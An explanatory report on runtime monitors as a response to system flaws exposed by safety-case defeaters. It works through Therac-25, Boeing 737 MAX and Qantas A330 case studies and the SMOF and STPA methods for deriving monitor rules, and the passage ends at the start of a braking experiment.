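# Runtime monitors as a response to flaws found in safety assurance

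## What are safety cases, defeaters and runtime monitors?

A runtime monitor is a component that observes a system while it operates and raises an alarm or intervenes when the system violates a stated property. It is usually separate from the system and much simpler. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) gives the example of airplanes, some of which carry simple monitors that check complex subsystems and trigger recovery when they detect a problem.

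Engineers can plan a monitor from the start of a design, or add one later when a safety analysis shows that the system can enter a hazardous condition. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby suggested the second approach in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (2024).

### Hazards, faults and failures

A hazard is a condition of a system that can lead to harm. Hazard analysis is the search for such conditions. One established method, HAZOP, uses guidewords to prompt engineers to ask what might happen if an output is late, wrong or absent. Engineers look for broken parts and also for parts that work as intended but can combine in a harmful way.

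Engineers who find a hazard try to eliminate it, and if they cannot, they mitigate it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, use fire as their example. The designers first try to remove sources of ignition and fuel. If that is impossible or inadequate, they install a fire suppression system. The suppression system may itself fail, which is a new hazard, so the analysis must be repeated. A monitor added to a system must be analyzed in the same way. Bloomfield and Rushby also warn that even the best methods of hazard analysis are imperfect, so some hazards are discovered only when the design is far advanced or the system is already built.

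Engineers also distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is a failed component or a mistake in the design or implementation. It can cause an error, which is an incorrect value or configuration in the system's internal state. An uncaught error can cause a failure, in which the system departs from its specified or expected behaviour. For example, if programmers enter the wrong wheel diameter in a train's speed controller, that mistake is the fault. The controller then calculates too low a speed, which is the error, and the train takes a curve too fast, which is the failure.

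Bloomfield and Rushby arrange these events in a model with four states: OK, error, safe failure and unsafe failure. A fault takes the system from OK to error. If a mechanism detects and corrects the error in time, the system returns to OK, which engineers call fault tolerance. Otherwise it fails. Failure management tries to make the failure safe, so that the train halts and the railway takes it out of service. An unsafe failure is a crash, and the system can recover even from that, for instance after the railway revises its signalling, but at considerable loss. Fault avoidance uses highly rigorous engineering to try to keep the system from ever leaving the OK state.

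A monitor acts once the system is in error or close to a hazardous condition, to prevent an unsafe failure. It leaves the underlying fault in place. In the aircraft designs that Littlewood and Rushby analyse, the monitor turns a potential malfunction into a loss of function, which is normally the safer way to fail.

Many errors are harmless, however, and a hazard can arise even when every component meets its requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby call the result a system failure, as opposed to a component failure, and count the accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island as examples.

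### Claims, argument and evidence

Testing alone cannot show that a critical system is safe enough. For a commercial aircraft, the acceptable rate of catastrophic failure is about one in a billion hours. If a system runs for some number of hours without failing, and testers know nothing else about it, the odds that it will run for the same number again without failing are only about even. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore calculate that testers would need around 115,000 years to support the aircraft figure, or more than a century with a thousand copies running at once.

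Engineers therefore have to give reasons, drawn from the design and the way they built it, for believing that the system will behave as it should. A safety case sets out those reasons as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. ("Assurance case" is the wider term, for any critical property, such as security.) *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) traces the structured safety case to the 1970s and its organisation around explicit claims to the 1990s. The older approach, certification against a standard, prescribes the evidence and leaves the claims and the argument largely implicit. *Runtime Certification* (Rushby, 2008) places the move to explicit argument in Britain, after inquiries into several petrochemical disasters.

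The claims of a safety case are statements about the system and its surroundings that may be true or false. The evidence consists of observations, tests and analyses. The argument connects the two, usually as a tree with the most important claim at the top. Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate it with a newly installed electric light. The top claim is that the light is OK. Three subclaims support it:

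- the bulb is OK;
- the switch is OK;
- the wiring is OK.

Each of these subclaims rests on its own evidence. Getting from the three subclaims to the top claim also requires a side claim that the bulb, switch and wiring are the only things anyone has to consider. Without it, the subclaims would make the conclusion likely but would not establish it. According to Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (2024), every branch of a finished case ends in evidence, an assumption, a reference to another completed case, or a residual risk, which is a known doubt or danger that the engineers explicitly accept and justify.

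### The life of a defeater

People who build a safety case for their own system tend to notice what supports it. One remedy is to record defeaters, which are doubts about the case that investigation either refutes or confirms.

Suppose a reviewer of the light's safety case suspects that the bulb, switch and wiring do not cover everything that matters. She attaches a defeater to the side claim. Even before anyone investigates the defeater, the side claim and the top claim above it no longer count as supported, and the engineers cannot close the case.

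When investigated, the doubt is that the light may work today but fail next month. Bloomfield and colleagues first divide this into three possibilities, that the bulb, the switch or the wiring is sound now but will soon fail. Evidence that the installer fitted a long-lasting LED bulb rules out the first, but the other two remain open, so the top claim is still unsupported. They add that in normal practice an engineer would take a shorter route and assume that the light could fail in the near future, which is enough to confirm the defeater.

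The engineers now have to change the case. They might redefine "OK" to mean that the light works today and will keep working for a specified time under a specified pattern of use, and add a branch about the future to the argument. In this example, the argument was mainly what was wrong. If the investigation had found frayed wiring, they would also have had to change the system or accept the flaw as a residual risk, which Bloomfield and colleagues allow only where the risk is suitably insignificant.

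Once the change is made, the doubt should no longer apply. The engineers can then refute the defeater against the revised case and keep it, with the reasoning beneath it, as commentary. It is no longer part of the argument, but a later developer or assessor with the same doubt can see how it was resolved.

### A proposal in a footnote

Bloomfield and colleagues compare a defeater to a hazard because it threatens an argument as a hazard threatens a system. Sometimes a doubt about the argument leads to a hazard that nobody had considered. In a footnote, they write that when a defeater reveals a flaw in the system itself, "one possible response is to add a runtime monitor" that detects the hazardous condition and masks it. Masking means acting on the condition so that it does not affect the rest of the system or its surroundings.

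The footnote is a single sentence in a report about how to record and assess defeaters. It contains no argument for preferring a monitor to a repair, and the word "possible" leaves that choice open. It cites three earlier works. Rushby's *Runtime Certification* proposes using the safety case itself as a source of properties to monitor. Littlewood and Rushby provide a bound on how often a system fails when a very simple and possibly fault-free monitor watches a complex component. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, provide a procedure in which engineers challenge the elements of a safety case one by one to find out what they need to monitor.

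Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's approach does not exactly fit the footnote, because it begins with challenges that might undermine the safety case after the system enters service, whereas the footnote concerns a flaw already found. Bloomfield and colleagues claim only that a systematic approach "can be developed along these lines".

### The parts of a monitored system

Littlewood and Rushby describe a design with two channels. The operational channel does all of the system's work and is often too complex for anyone to claim that it is free of faults. The monitor channel only checks whether the operational channel has failed or is behaving unsafely, and signals an alarm if so. Both channels take their information from sensors, and in some designs they use the same ones.

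A monitor's alarm does nothing by itself, so the design also needs a response mechanism. In Littlewood and Rushby's account, other systems ignore the output of a channel whose monitor is signalling an alarm, and some larger system makes up for the lost function. This works well for aircraft, which already carry spares, such as extra engines and air data sources, in case of physical breakdown. It works much less well for a system with no substitute, where losing the function may itself be dangerous.

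In their report on AI systems, Bloomfield and Rushby describe a hypothetical unmanned aircraft flown by a machine-learned controller. The flight is safe as long as the aircraft stays inside a specified block of airspace. A conventional navigation system determines the aircraft's position and checks it against the boundary. If the aircraft crosses the boundary, a conventional guidance system overrides the controller. The monitor needs no information about the cause, so the same check works for any fault that would carry the aircraft out of its airspace. The example is favourable, though, because the hazard can be defined entirely by one measurable quantity, position.

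Most monitors have less information about the system. *Specifying Safety Monitors for Autonomous Systems using Model-checking* describes the monitor as a separate safety channel that only partly observes the system, so it cannot check what it cannot sense. Sharing equipment with the system limits the monitor further. On the train with the wrong wheel diameter, a monitor that took its speed reading from the controller would not detect the error, but one with its own radar could apply the brakes.

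### Monitoring and testing

Runtime verification is the field that builds monitors from formal specifications and uses them to check a system's executions against those specifications. Rushby notes that some people treat it as a form of testing that developers do before release, while others use it to monitor the system in service. This report is concerned with the second use.

Testers choose their cases in advance, and a failed test sends the developers back to the design. A monitor instead checks the situations that actually arise, foreseen or not, and its alarm has to bring a response while the system is still running. However, Cardoso and colleagues, in *Extending Attack-Fault Trees with Runtime Verification*, call the technique non-exhaustive because a monitor analyses only the events that the running system generates, not every possible state. A year without alarms is some evidence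 about the conditions the system met that year, but much weaker evidence about conditions it has yet to meet. Rushby accordingly does not propose runtime methods as a replacement for assurance before deployment.

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy use the term "runtime monitor" more broadly, to include procedures for checking and recording events, such as reports of changes to a vehicle after it enters service. These checks alert the operator that the safety case may no longer hold, but they do not mask anything by themselves.

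### From the reference monitor to runtime verification

The idea of a small, separate checker became prominent in computer security before safety engineers adopted it. In 1972 a panel working for the US Air Force studied computers that people with different security clearances had to share. A malicious user who could write programs might take control of the operating system and read anything on the machine. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described the panel's solution, a reference monitor that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do.

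Anderson required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, to run on every reference, and to be small enough to analyse and test completely. He used these conditions to reject Honeywell's GCOS III, an operating system of the day. Most of it ran in a mode that suspended the memory checks, and with its supporting software it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. The condition on size has lasted best, and Littlewood and Rushby's case for monitors also depends on the monitor being simple enough for engineers to claim credibly that it contains no critical fault.

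On another point, the 1972 study is in tension with the 2024 footnote. Anderson wanted security built in from the beginning, and wrote of any other system that "there is little chance that it can be made secure by retrofit". A monitor that engineers add after a defeater has exposed a flaw is a retrofit. His warning applies only partly, because he had in mind an intelligent adversary trying to get around the checks, and a design flaw involves no such adversary. The requirement that nothing bypass the monitor still applies, and it is harder to meet in a system whose designers never planned for one.

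Later work showed that monitoring can ensure only what logicians call safety properties, which state that something bad does not happen. It cannot ensure a liveness property, such as "the pumps will eventually move fuel", because however long an observer has waited, the good thing may still happen later. Adding a deadline solves this, so a monitor can check that the pumps activate at least once an hour. For the limit to safety properties, Rushby cites his own analysis, from a 1986 symposium, and its development by Wika and Knight in 1995 and by Schneider in 2000.

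Runtime verification then automated the construction of monitors. Its tools can take a property written in a suitable formal language and generate an efficient monitor that is provably correct with respect to that property. The proof does not show that the property was the right one to check, and Rushby's 2008 paper was about how to choose the property. Rushby acknowledged that monitoring had long been used for error detection and recovery, and he described the main novelty of his approach as deriving the monitored properties from an assurance case.

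## When is a monitor a better response to a flaw than a repair?

A monitor is only one way engineers can respond when a defeater reveals a flaw in a system. The table compares it with the alternatives, using the earlier example of the train with the wrong wheel diameter.

| Response | On the train | What it costs | What it leaves unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the flaw | Enter the correct diameter | Finding the cause, changing the design, and repeating tests and analysis | Other faults with the same effect, and any new fault that the repair introduces |
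| Redesign the concept of operation | Measure speed by radar, so that wheel size no longer matters | Usually the most work, since much of the old evidence no longer applies | The hazards of the new design |
| Restrict the conditions of use | Lower the speed limit on curves | Lost performance, and reliance on people to keep to the restriction | The flaw itself |
| Add a monitor | Fit a separate radar that applies the brakes above a set speed | A new component to build, analyse and maintain, and some unnecessary stops | The flaw itself, and any hazardous condition that the monitor fails to detect |
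| Accept a residual risk | Keep running the train and record why the error is tolerable | Little work, but a continuing chance of harm | The flaw, and the possibility that the estimate of its risk is wrong |

A repair is better than a monitor if engineers understand the cause of the flaw and can show that they have removed it, because safety then does not depend on an extra component working when danger arises. Engineers often combine responses, and they usually restrict operation first because new operating instructions take days, while a new design takes months or years.

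### Conditions for choosing a monitor

A monitor is a sound choice under four conditions:

- **Observation.** The monitor can detect the hazardous condition from information that the flaw does not corrupt.
- **Time.** It can do so early enough for the response to take effect.
- **A safe response.** The response leaves the system in a state that is safer than the one it interrupts.
- **A stubborn cause.** The engineers cannot remove the cause with confidence. They may be unable to find it, to show that they have found all of it, or to prevent it from recurring.

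A monitor cannot work without observation, time and a safe response. The safe response is often the hardest to provide. A train can stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot, so switching off one of its functions is safe only if the pilots can fly without it.

Accidents, not prior safety analysis, exposed the flaws in the three cases below. The cases are therefore evidence about how to respond to a known flaw, but they do not show that a search for defeaters would have found these flaws before the accidents.

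### Therac-25

The Therac-25, built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), was a radiotherapy machine that treated tumours with either electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed a beam current about 100 times greater than electron treatment, because a filter on a rotating turntable absorbed much of the output. If the machine fired the stronger beam with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient received a massive overdose. Manufacturers had traditionally used electromechanical interlocks to prevent this, but AECL replaced many of them with software checks. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, some of them fatal.

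AECL's 1983 safety analysis had explicitly left out software errors. When a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, received an overdose in July 1985, the company's engineers could not reproduce the malfunction. They suspected one of the microswitches that indicated the turntable's position, so they modified the switches and the related software. AECL then claimed that the machine was at least five orders of magnitude safer, but admitted to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it could not be sure of the cause. A consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended an independent device to verify the turntable's position, and a Canadian regulator also asked for one. AECL did not install it, and four more overdoses followed.

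A hospital physicist in Tyler, Texas, reproduced the fault in April 1986, after two patients there had received fatal overdoses. The operator had typed "x" for X-ray, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons. If she made the correction quickly, the software could leave the data-entry phase before it had registered every change. A different software defect caused the last overdose, in Yakima, Washington.

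The machine's existing protection measured the dose incorrectly and stopped the beam too late. The chambers that measured the dose saturated and gave a low reading, and an interlock shut off the beam only after about 0.3 seconds. Simulations of the first Tyler accident gave a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads, where the doctors had prescribed 180.

The FDA required a hardware interlock on the turntable in addition to software corrections for the known bugs. In a memorandum that Leveson and Turner reproduce, one of its directors wrote that he was "not convinced that there are not other software glitches" that could cause serious injury. AECL also added a hardware circuit that detects an unsafe level of radiation and halts the beam after a single pulse. In the meantime, the FDA judged that AECL's interim operating instructions left too much risk, and at its request AECL advised clinics to stop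 routine treatment.

The software corrections removed known flaws, and the new circuit masked any that remained. Like the airspace check on the unmanned aircraft, the circuit works whatever the cause, and stopping the beam is safe for the patient. AECL's next safety analysis found four potentially hazardous subsystems that the corrective plan did not yet cover, which supported the FDA's caution. An FDA official later wrote that the agency could not be certain it had found every software problem, but was confident that the added safety features would prevent catastrophic consequences.

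### Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the model before it, mounted higher and further forward. In some manoeuvres outside normal flight, these engines make the control column feel lighter than US regulations allow. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). When the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) is high, MCAS moves the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

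The original version of MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor. On October 29, 2018, a wrongly calibrated sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. The crash killed all 189 people on board.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, responded first with instructions to pilots. The crew of the same aircraft's previous flight had faced the same malfunction, switched off the stabiliser motor and landed safely. According to its own review (FAA, 2020), the agency concluded that an average crew could do the same, and on November 7 it ordered a revised procedure as an interim measure. Four months later Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after another sensor failure, killing 157 people. Flight data showed that neither of the crews that crashed could effectively manage the stabiliser's movements together with the failure's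 many other effects in the cockpit, so the earlier crew's success had been weak evidence that other crews could cope.

The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) replaced that order and required new flight-control software. The software compares the two angle-of-attack sensors. If they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees for longer than a set time, it disables MCAS and the related speed-trim function for the rest of the flight and turns on a warning light. Boeing based the threshold on the sensors' tolerances and on normal differences in airflow between the two sides of the fuselage. A much lower threshold would disable MCAS needlessly, and a much higher one would let false readings through. A separate alert warns the pilots when the sensors disagree by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds, but it does not disable anything.

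This comparison masks the effect of a faulty sensor. Boeing could not prevent all sensor faults, because a bird strike can bend a sensor at any time, but it did fix flaws in MCAS itself. MCAS now activates only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and it stops before the stabiliser moves too far for the pilots to counter with the control column. Boeing could not remove MCAS altogether, because the aircraft needs it to meet the handling regulations and Boeing proposed no substitute. Disabling it for the rest of one flight is acceptable, however, because Boeing and the FAA tested the aircraft near the stall and found that its behaviour met the requirements with or without MCAS.

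The new design also includes an accepted risk. If the aircraft's electronics detect an electrical failure in one sensor, MCAS keeps running on the other, with no second reading to check it against. The FAA considered a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable, and the new limits would allow only one MCAS command if it happened.

Another part of the 737 MAX redesign is closer to what Bloomfield and colleagues meant, because analysis found the flaw and engineers responded with a monitor. The two crashes prompted Boeing and the FAA to review the safety analysis, and they found that a very unlikely failure inside a flight control computer could also drive the stabiliser the wrong way, and that the pilots would have to react quickly. Boeing added a monitor through which each of the two computers checks the other's stabiliser commands against its own calculation. If they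 disagree for a total of one second, the monitor blocks the faulty computer's commands.

### The Airbus A330 near Learmonth

On October 7, 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia suddenly pitched nose down. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were hurt, many of them because they were not wearing seat belts. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) traces the dive to a combination of two faults. One of the aircraft's three air data units was producing brief false values, or spikes, and the flight control computers mishandled them.

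The computers already had a way of masking bad data. They normally used the average angle of attack from units 1 and 2, and compared all three units for consistency. If unit 1 or 2 deviated from the others, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds, then accepted the next value as valid. A second spike that was present 1.2 seconds after the first began therefore passed through, and the computers lowered the nose in response to a false angle of attack.

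An earlier repair had introduced this flaw. In December 1991, a test flight of the closely related A340 showed that the original algorithm could reject a correct reading when the other two were wrong. Airbus redesigned the algorithm and added the 1.2-second memory. In its safety assessment, Airbus recognised that false data could cause a dive, but the only cause it identified was two units failing at once, with a probability below one in a billion per flight hour. It missed repeated spikes from a single unit.

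After the accident, Airbus removed the 1.2-second memory, which eliminated the known flaw. The new software also checks each unit's angle-of-attack values for inconsistency or oscillation and rejects a faulty unit for the rest of the flight.

The air data unit's spikes had occurred only three times in more than 128 million hours of operation, and extensive testing never established their exact origin. The manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, could not remove a cause that nobody had identified, so it masked the fault by improving the unit's ability to detect the failure and stop transmitting.

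Until the new software was ready, Airbus relied on a procedure, as the FAA had with the 737 MAX. Eight days after the accident, it told pilots to switch off a unit that showed certain signs of failure. When another Qantas A330 developed the same fault that December, the crew switched off the unit's air data after 28 seconds and the aircraft did not dive. This procedure worked better than the FAA's, probably because the pilots had a specific fault message that called for a simple action. It still did not stop all the faulty data, and Airbus had to revise it.

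Airbus might have tried to justify the flaw as a residual risk, since one such dive in 28 million flight hours was within the certification limit for an event of that severity. The ATSB still called the flaw "very undesirable", and a repair was available.

### Complexity and concealment

One objection to monitors is that the complexity they add creates new ways for a system to fail. The A330 accident supports this objection, because the code that commanded the dive had been acting on the output of a filter meant to keep out bad data. The ATSB notes that extra input checks could have prevented the accident, but that designers have to weigh such checks against the risk of new errors and unnecessary complexity. Northrop Grumman had a similar problem when some of its options for improving fault detection interfered with the unit's most frequent tasks.

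The work on the 737 MAX shows how one monitor can lead to another. During flight tests of the new software, a warning light came on because the two computers were working from different input data. Boeing revised the software. To reduce false alarms from an existing monitor, it also made the standby computer use some of the active computer's commands directly. Certain failures could corrupt those commands, so Boeing added another monitor to check them.

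A monitor can also conceal a fault and give people a reason not to look for it. The Therac-20, an earlier AECL machine, contained the same bug that caused the Tyler overdoses, but its hardware circuits prevented the beam from turning on. At the University of Chicago, the machine blew fuses and tripped breakers up to three times a week whenever a new class of students began using it. Nobody traced this to the software until after the Tyler accidents, when a physicist found that the students were triggering the bug by editing the settings in unusual ways. By then, as Leveson and Turner explain, AECL had reused Therac-20 software routines in the Therac-25, which lacked the protective circuits.

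Redundancy had a similar effect on the A330. The unit that failed near Learmonth had produced spikes on the same aircraft in 2006. The crew switched it off, the flight continued normally, and maintenance staff found nothing wrong. The ATSB considered it reasonable that nobody investigated further, since a single failed unit usually has no effect on a flight. But the event was a missed opportunity to find both faults before anyone was hurt.

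These are good reasons not to substitute a monitor for a repair that engineers know how to make, but they are weaker reasons against monitors in general, because repairs can also create false confidence. After the Hamilton accident, AECL repaired a switch that was probably not the cause and claimed a large improvement in safety. When a patient at Yakima developed burns a few months later, hospital staff ruled out an overdose partly because of that claim. Leveson and Turner conclude that fixing bugs one at a time does not make a system safe, since "there is always another software bug".

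Leveson and Turner point out that most computer-related accidents come from errors in the requirements, such as a situation that nobody considered. The A330's computers, for example, did what their designers had specified. Checking a program against its specification will not reveal such a flaw. A monitor might catch its effects, but only if the monitor's requirements do not have the same omission.

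In all three cases the engineers repaired the flaws they understood and used monitors for causes they could not identify or prevent. This answers most of the objection about neglecting repairs, but a monitor may still hide a fault. The 737 MAX design deals with this danger by making the monitor's actions visible. When the software disables MCAS, it records a fault for maintenance staff. If the monitor between the two computers has acted during a flight, a light comes on after landing, and under the checklist, the crew may not take off again while it is lit. The blown fuses in Chicago were visible too, so such a signal helps only if someone is required to find out what triggered it.

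## How does a hazard analysis show what to monitor?

A hazard analysis usually describes hazards in ordinary language, such as "the robot hits someone with its arm". Before engineers can build a monitor, they have to translate that description into a condition on quantities that the monitor's sensors can measure. This step takes judgment, and much of the work on monitoring leaves it out.

*STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection* (Gautham, Bakirtzis et al., 2022) points out that most monitoring tools focus on expressing properties and extracting data from the running system. Their developers assume that an earlier safety analysis will supply the property. *ProbGuard* (2025), which predicts when an AI agent or other autonomous system will become unsafe, is a recent example. Its basic property is AG ¬*unsafe*, which means that the system never reaches a state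 labelled unsafe. This formula would suit almost any system because it leaves "unsafe" undefined. Defining it is the hard part, and ProbGuard relies on domain experts to do so.

Engineers in robotics have usually written a monitor's rules ad hoc, according to *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems*, a work from LAAS-CNRS, a research laboratory in Toulouse, France. The laboratory developed a more systematic method called SMOF (Safety Monitoring Framework). *SMOF* (Machin, Guiochet and colleagues, 2018) is the main account of the method. Masson's *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems* (2019) applied it to a new robot and extended it.

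### From deviations to safety invariants

One of SMOF's test cases is a factory robot from the German company KUKA. It has a jointed arm on a mobile platform and carries boxes of parts around a workspace it shares with people.

The method begins with HAZOP-UML, a form of HAZOP described in *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (Guiochet, 2016). In a chemical plant, analysts apply the HAZOP guidewords to quantities such as temperature and flow. The choice is less obvious for a robot, so Guiochet applies them to the elements of diagrams drawn in UML, a standard notation for describing software and systems. These diagrams show the conditions that must hold before, during and after each task, and the order in which the person and the robot exchange messages or make physical contact.

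Guiochet's main example is a robot that helps patients stand up and walk. One condition for standing up is that the robot is in front of the patient. The analyst applies the guideword "no" to this condition, which gives a deviation in which the patient tries to stand while the robot is out of position, and may fall. They enter each deviation in a table with its effects, severity and possible causes, and recommend a safeguard.

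For the KUKA robot, the analyst considered 2,520 deviations and found a meaningful interpretation for 152. The work took less than half a person-month. Masson, Machin and colleagues (2016) report in *Safety MOnitoring Framework (SMOF)* that about 100 lines of the analysis had a non-zero severity, and that the team derived 13 safety invariants from the analysis. A safety invariant is a condition on observable quantities that must always hold to avoid a given hazard. One of the 13 was that the arm must not extend beyond the platform while the platform moves.

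The monitor could handle only seven of the 13 invariants. Masson found a similar split for a robot that the French company Sterela was developing to measure the brightness of runway lights. The analysis covered 1,623 deviations. Of these, 97 had a non-zero severity, which were grouped into ten hazards. Masson assigned four to the monitor, five to operating rules and one to the robot's mechanical structure. For example, a monitor on the robot cannot make sure that the runway is closed to aircraft, so the control tower has to confirm this before each mission.

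Sometimes the condition to monitor follows only indirectly from the hazard. One of the four hazards was that nobody could clear the runway if an aircraft had to make an emergency landing. The designers first planned for the robot to drive itself away, but its navigation, battery, sensors and motors would all have needed to be highly reliable. Masson proposed instead that the operator should always know where the robot is and go to fetch it. The resulting invariant was that the robot must not move if its communication link is down. This protects the runway only if an operator is available. The analysis treated the lack of an operator as a separate hazard and left it to an operating rule.

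Masson acknowledges that no method exists for turning a hazard and its causes into invariants when the monitor cannot observe the hazard directly. Engineers do this by hand, and the result depends on their expertise. The later steps of SMOF are much more automatic, but their results can only be as good as the invariants.

### The mobile robot example

In Masson's model of the KUKA robot, the invariant is slightly weaker. The arm must not be extended when the platform reaches a set maximum speed. The monitor observes the platform's speed and whether the arm is folded or extended.

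Maximum speed with the arm extended is a catastrophic state that the model treats as irreversible, so the monitor has to act before the system reaches it. SMOF adds a margin, a band of speeds just below the maximum. Engineers set its width from the worst-case time that the monitor and the brakes need. Speed then has three possible values (low, within the margin, or at or above the maximum) and the arm has two, which gives six states.

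SMOF's tool automatically identifies the warning states, from which the robot could reach the catastrophic state in one step. A slow platform with its arm extended is safe, because its speed has to pass through the margin before it becomes too high. If the speed is already within the margin, the robot is in a warning state even with its arm folded, because the platform could accelerate and the arm extend in the same step.

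Engineers then list the interventions available to the monitor. They describe each by its effect and by the conditions under which it works:

- **Braking the platform** stops its speed from rising. It works only if the speed has just entered the margin, because later there may not be enough distance left.
- **Blocking the arm** keeps it folded. It works only if the arm is folded already.

The tool searches for a way to assign interventions to warning states. It uses NuSMV, a model checker, which tests whether a property holds in every state a model can reach. The search builds up candidate rules one warning state at a time and abandons a line of search as soon as it can rule it out.

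SMOF requires a solution to have two properties, safety and permissiveness, and expresses both in computation tree logic, a language for describing a system's possible futures. Safety is AG ¬*catastrophic*, meaning that no possible future contains the catastrophic state. Permissiveness ensures that the robot can still do useful work. Without it, a monitor that kept the brakes on permanently would count as a solution. SMOF's standard version of permissiveness is AG EF *s* for every non-catastrophic state *s*, meaning that the robot can still get to *s* from every state it can reach.

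The table shows the result with the brakes alone and with both interventions.

| Platform speed | Arm | Type of state | Brakes only | Brakes and arm block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Folded | Safe | No action | No action |
| Low | Extended | Safe | No action | No action |
| Within the margin | Folded | Warning | Brake | Block the arm |
| Within the margin | Extended | Warning | Brake | Brake |
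| Maximum or above | Folded | Warning | Never reached | Block the arm |
| Maximum or above | Extended | Catastrophic | Never reached | Never reached |

If the monitor can only apply the brakes, it is safe but not permissive. It brakes whenever the speed enters the margin, so the robot can never travel fast, even with its arm folded. The tool therefore reports that no solution exists.

When the engineers add the arm block, the tool finds exactly one solution. In that solution, the monitor brakes if the arm is extended when the speed enters the margin. If the arm is folded, the monitor keeps it folded until the platform slows down. This also helps the brakes to work, because the arm cannot extend while the speed is within the margin, so the monitor never has to start braking halfway through the margin.

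NuSMV's result is a proof about a model with six states, so engineers need separate evidence that the real brakes stop the platform within the margin and that the speed sensor is accurate.

### When no rule is both safe and permissive

The tool does not show why a search failed. To find out, Masson first removed the permissiveness requirement and searched again. If a solution then appears, the available interventions can keep the system safe, but only by restricting it too much. If none appears, the monitor needs other interventions or a less demanding invariant.

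Engineers can respond to a failed search in several ways:

- **Add an intervention.** The arm block is an example. It may require new actuators or more reliable versions of existing ones, which can be expensive.
- **Add an observation.** The runway robot has to pass its sensor 15 to 20 centimetres above the lights, so a monitor that stopped it near every obstacle would prevent it from working. Masson let the monitor distinguish low obstacles from high ones, and also added an intervention that restricts the robot's turns.
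- **Relax permissiveness.** If the KUKA robot never needs to travel fast, the engineers can accept the version with brakes alone. For the runway robot's rule about prohibited zones, Masson required only that it could reach every state from its starting point, not from every other state. The monitor's intervention may then restrict the robot for the rest of the mission.
- **Weaken the safety requirement.** Another of the KUKA invariants was that the robot must not tilt a box too far, in case parts fell on someone. The monitor could stop the arm from rotating, but it could not stop the gripper from picking up a box when it was already tilted. The engineers first limited the invariant to places outside the storage area, where KUKA considered falling parts less dangerous. They later found that letting the monitor lock the gripper made this concession unnecessary.

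LAAS-CNRS reports that the standard permissiveness requirement is often the obstacle because it is very demanding. Masson therefore extended SMOF so that engineers can specify only the states that the robot's tasks require. This requirement is less demanding, but if engineers leave out a state that the robot needs, the tool may return a rule that stops the robot from doing its job.

The search also becomes impractical for larger models. Masson's full model of the runway robot's collisions had 94 warning states, and the more thorough search could not finish in a realistic time. A faster version finished in four minutes but found nothing, because it discards some valid solutions. Masson wrote a rule by hand, and the model checker NuSMV confirmed that it was safe and permissive. Engineers can therefore use NuSMV to verify a rule even when the search cannot find one.

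Because SMOF treats each invariant separately, the engineers must finally check that the rules do not conflict. For example, a car might have one rule to brake when it is too close to the vehicle ahead and another to accelerate when the vehicle behind is too close. If both applied at once, the monitor could create a hazard. Masson found no such conflict among the runway robot's four rules, but the check relies on the engineers to specify which interventions are incompatible.

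### Monitors derived from unsafe control actions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method based on an accident model by Nancy Leveson, starts from the commands that control a system. It suits the accidents that Bloomfield and Rushby call system failures, in which every component may meet its requirements.

Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, which shows each controller, the commands it sends and the feedback it receives. For each command, they ask when it would be hazardous if the controller:

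- did not give it;
- gave it;
- gave it too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- stopped it too soon or applied it for too long.

An unsafe control action is a command that is hazardous in a particular context. For example, braking that is early enough on a dry road may be too late on snow. To make the context precise, analysts can list the possible values of the relevant variables in a table and decide for each combination whether the command is hazardous. *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024) describes how to translate the unsafe control actions into temporal logic formulas, which monitoring tools can often use.

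The last step is to look for the causes of the unsafe control actions. Gautham and colleagues use the unsafe control actions to decide what to monitor, and the causes to decide where to monitor it. They propose one type of monitor for causes in the data a controller receives, another for causes in the network that carries its messages, and a third for causes in the controller's own processing.

The case study is a simplified model of a car's automatic emergency braking system. The braking controller estimates how soon the car will hit the most important object ahead, which may be a vehicle or a pedestrian. It warns the driver first. If the driver does not brake enough, it applies two stages of partial braking and then full braking. It also sends a status signal to a separate speed controller, which should release the throttle.

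Gautham and colleagues give a partial list of 15 unsafe control actions for this system. In one scenario, the car brakes while the speed controller continues to accelerate. This puts undue strain on the brakes, which may fail. This behaviour can have three causes, and each needs a monitor in a different place.

| Cause | Property to monitor | Location of the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| The speed controller ignores the status signal | If the status shows any level of braking, the throttle is released | Speed controller |
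| The signal arrives late | The time between successive messages stays below a set limit | Communication network |
| The braking controller does not update the status | If deceleration exceeds a set value, the status is not zero | Braking controller |

### The emergency braking experiment

Gautham and colleagues tested these monitors in Simulink, a program for simulating engineered systems. They deliberately introduced faults and recorded which monitors detected them.

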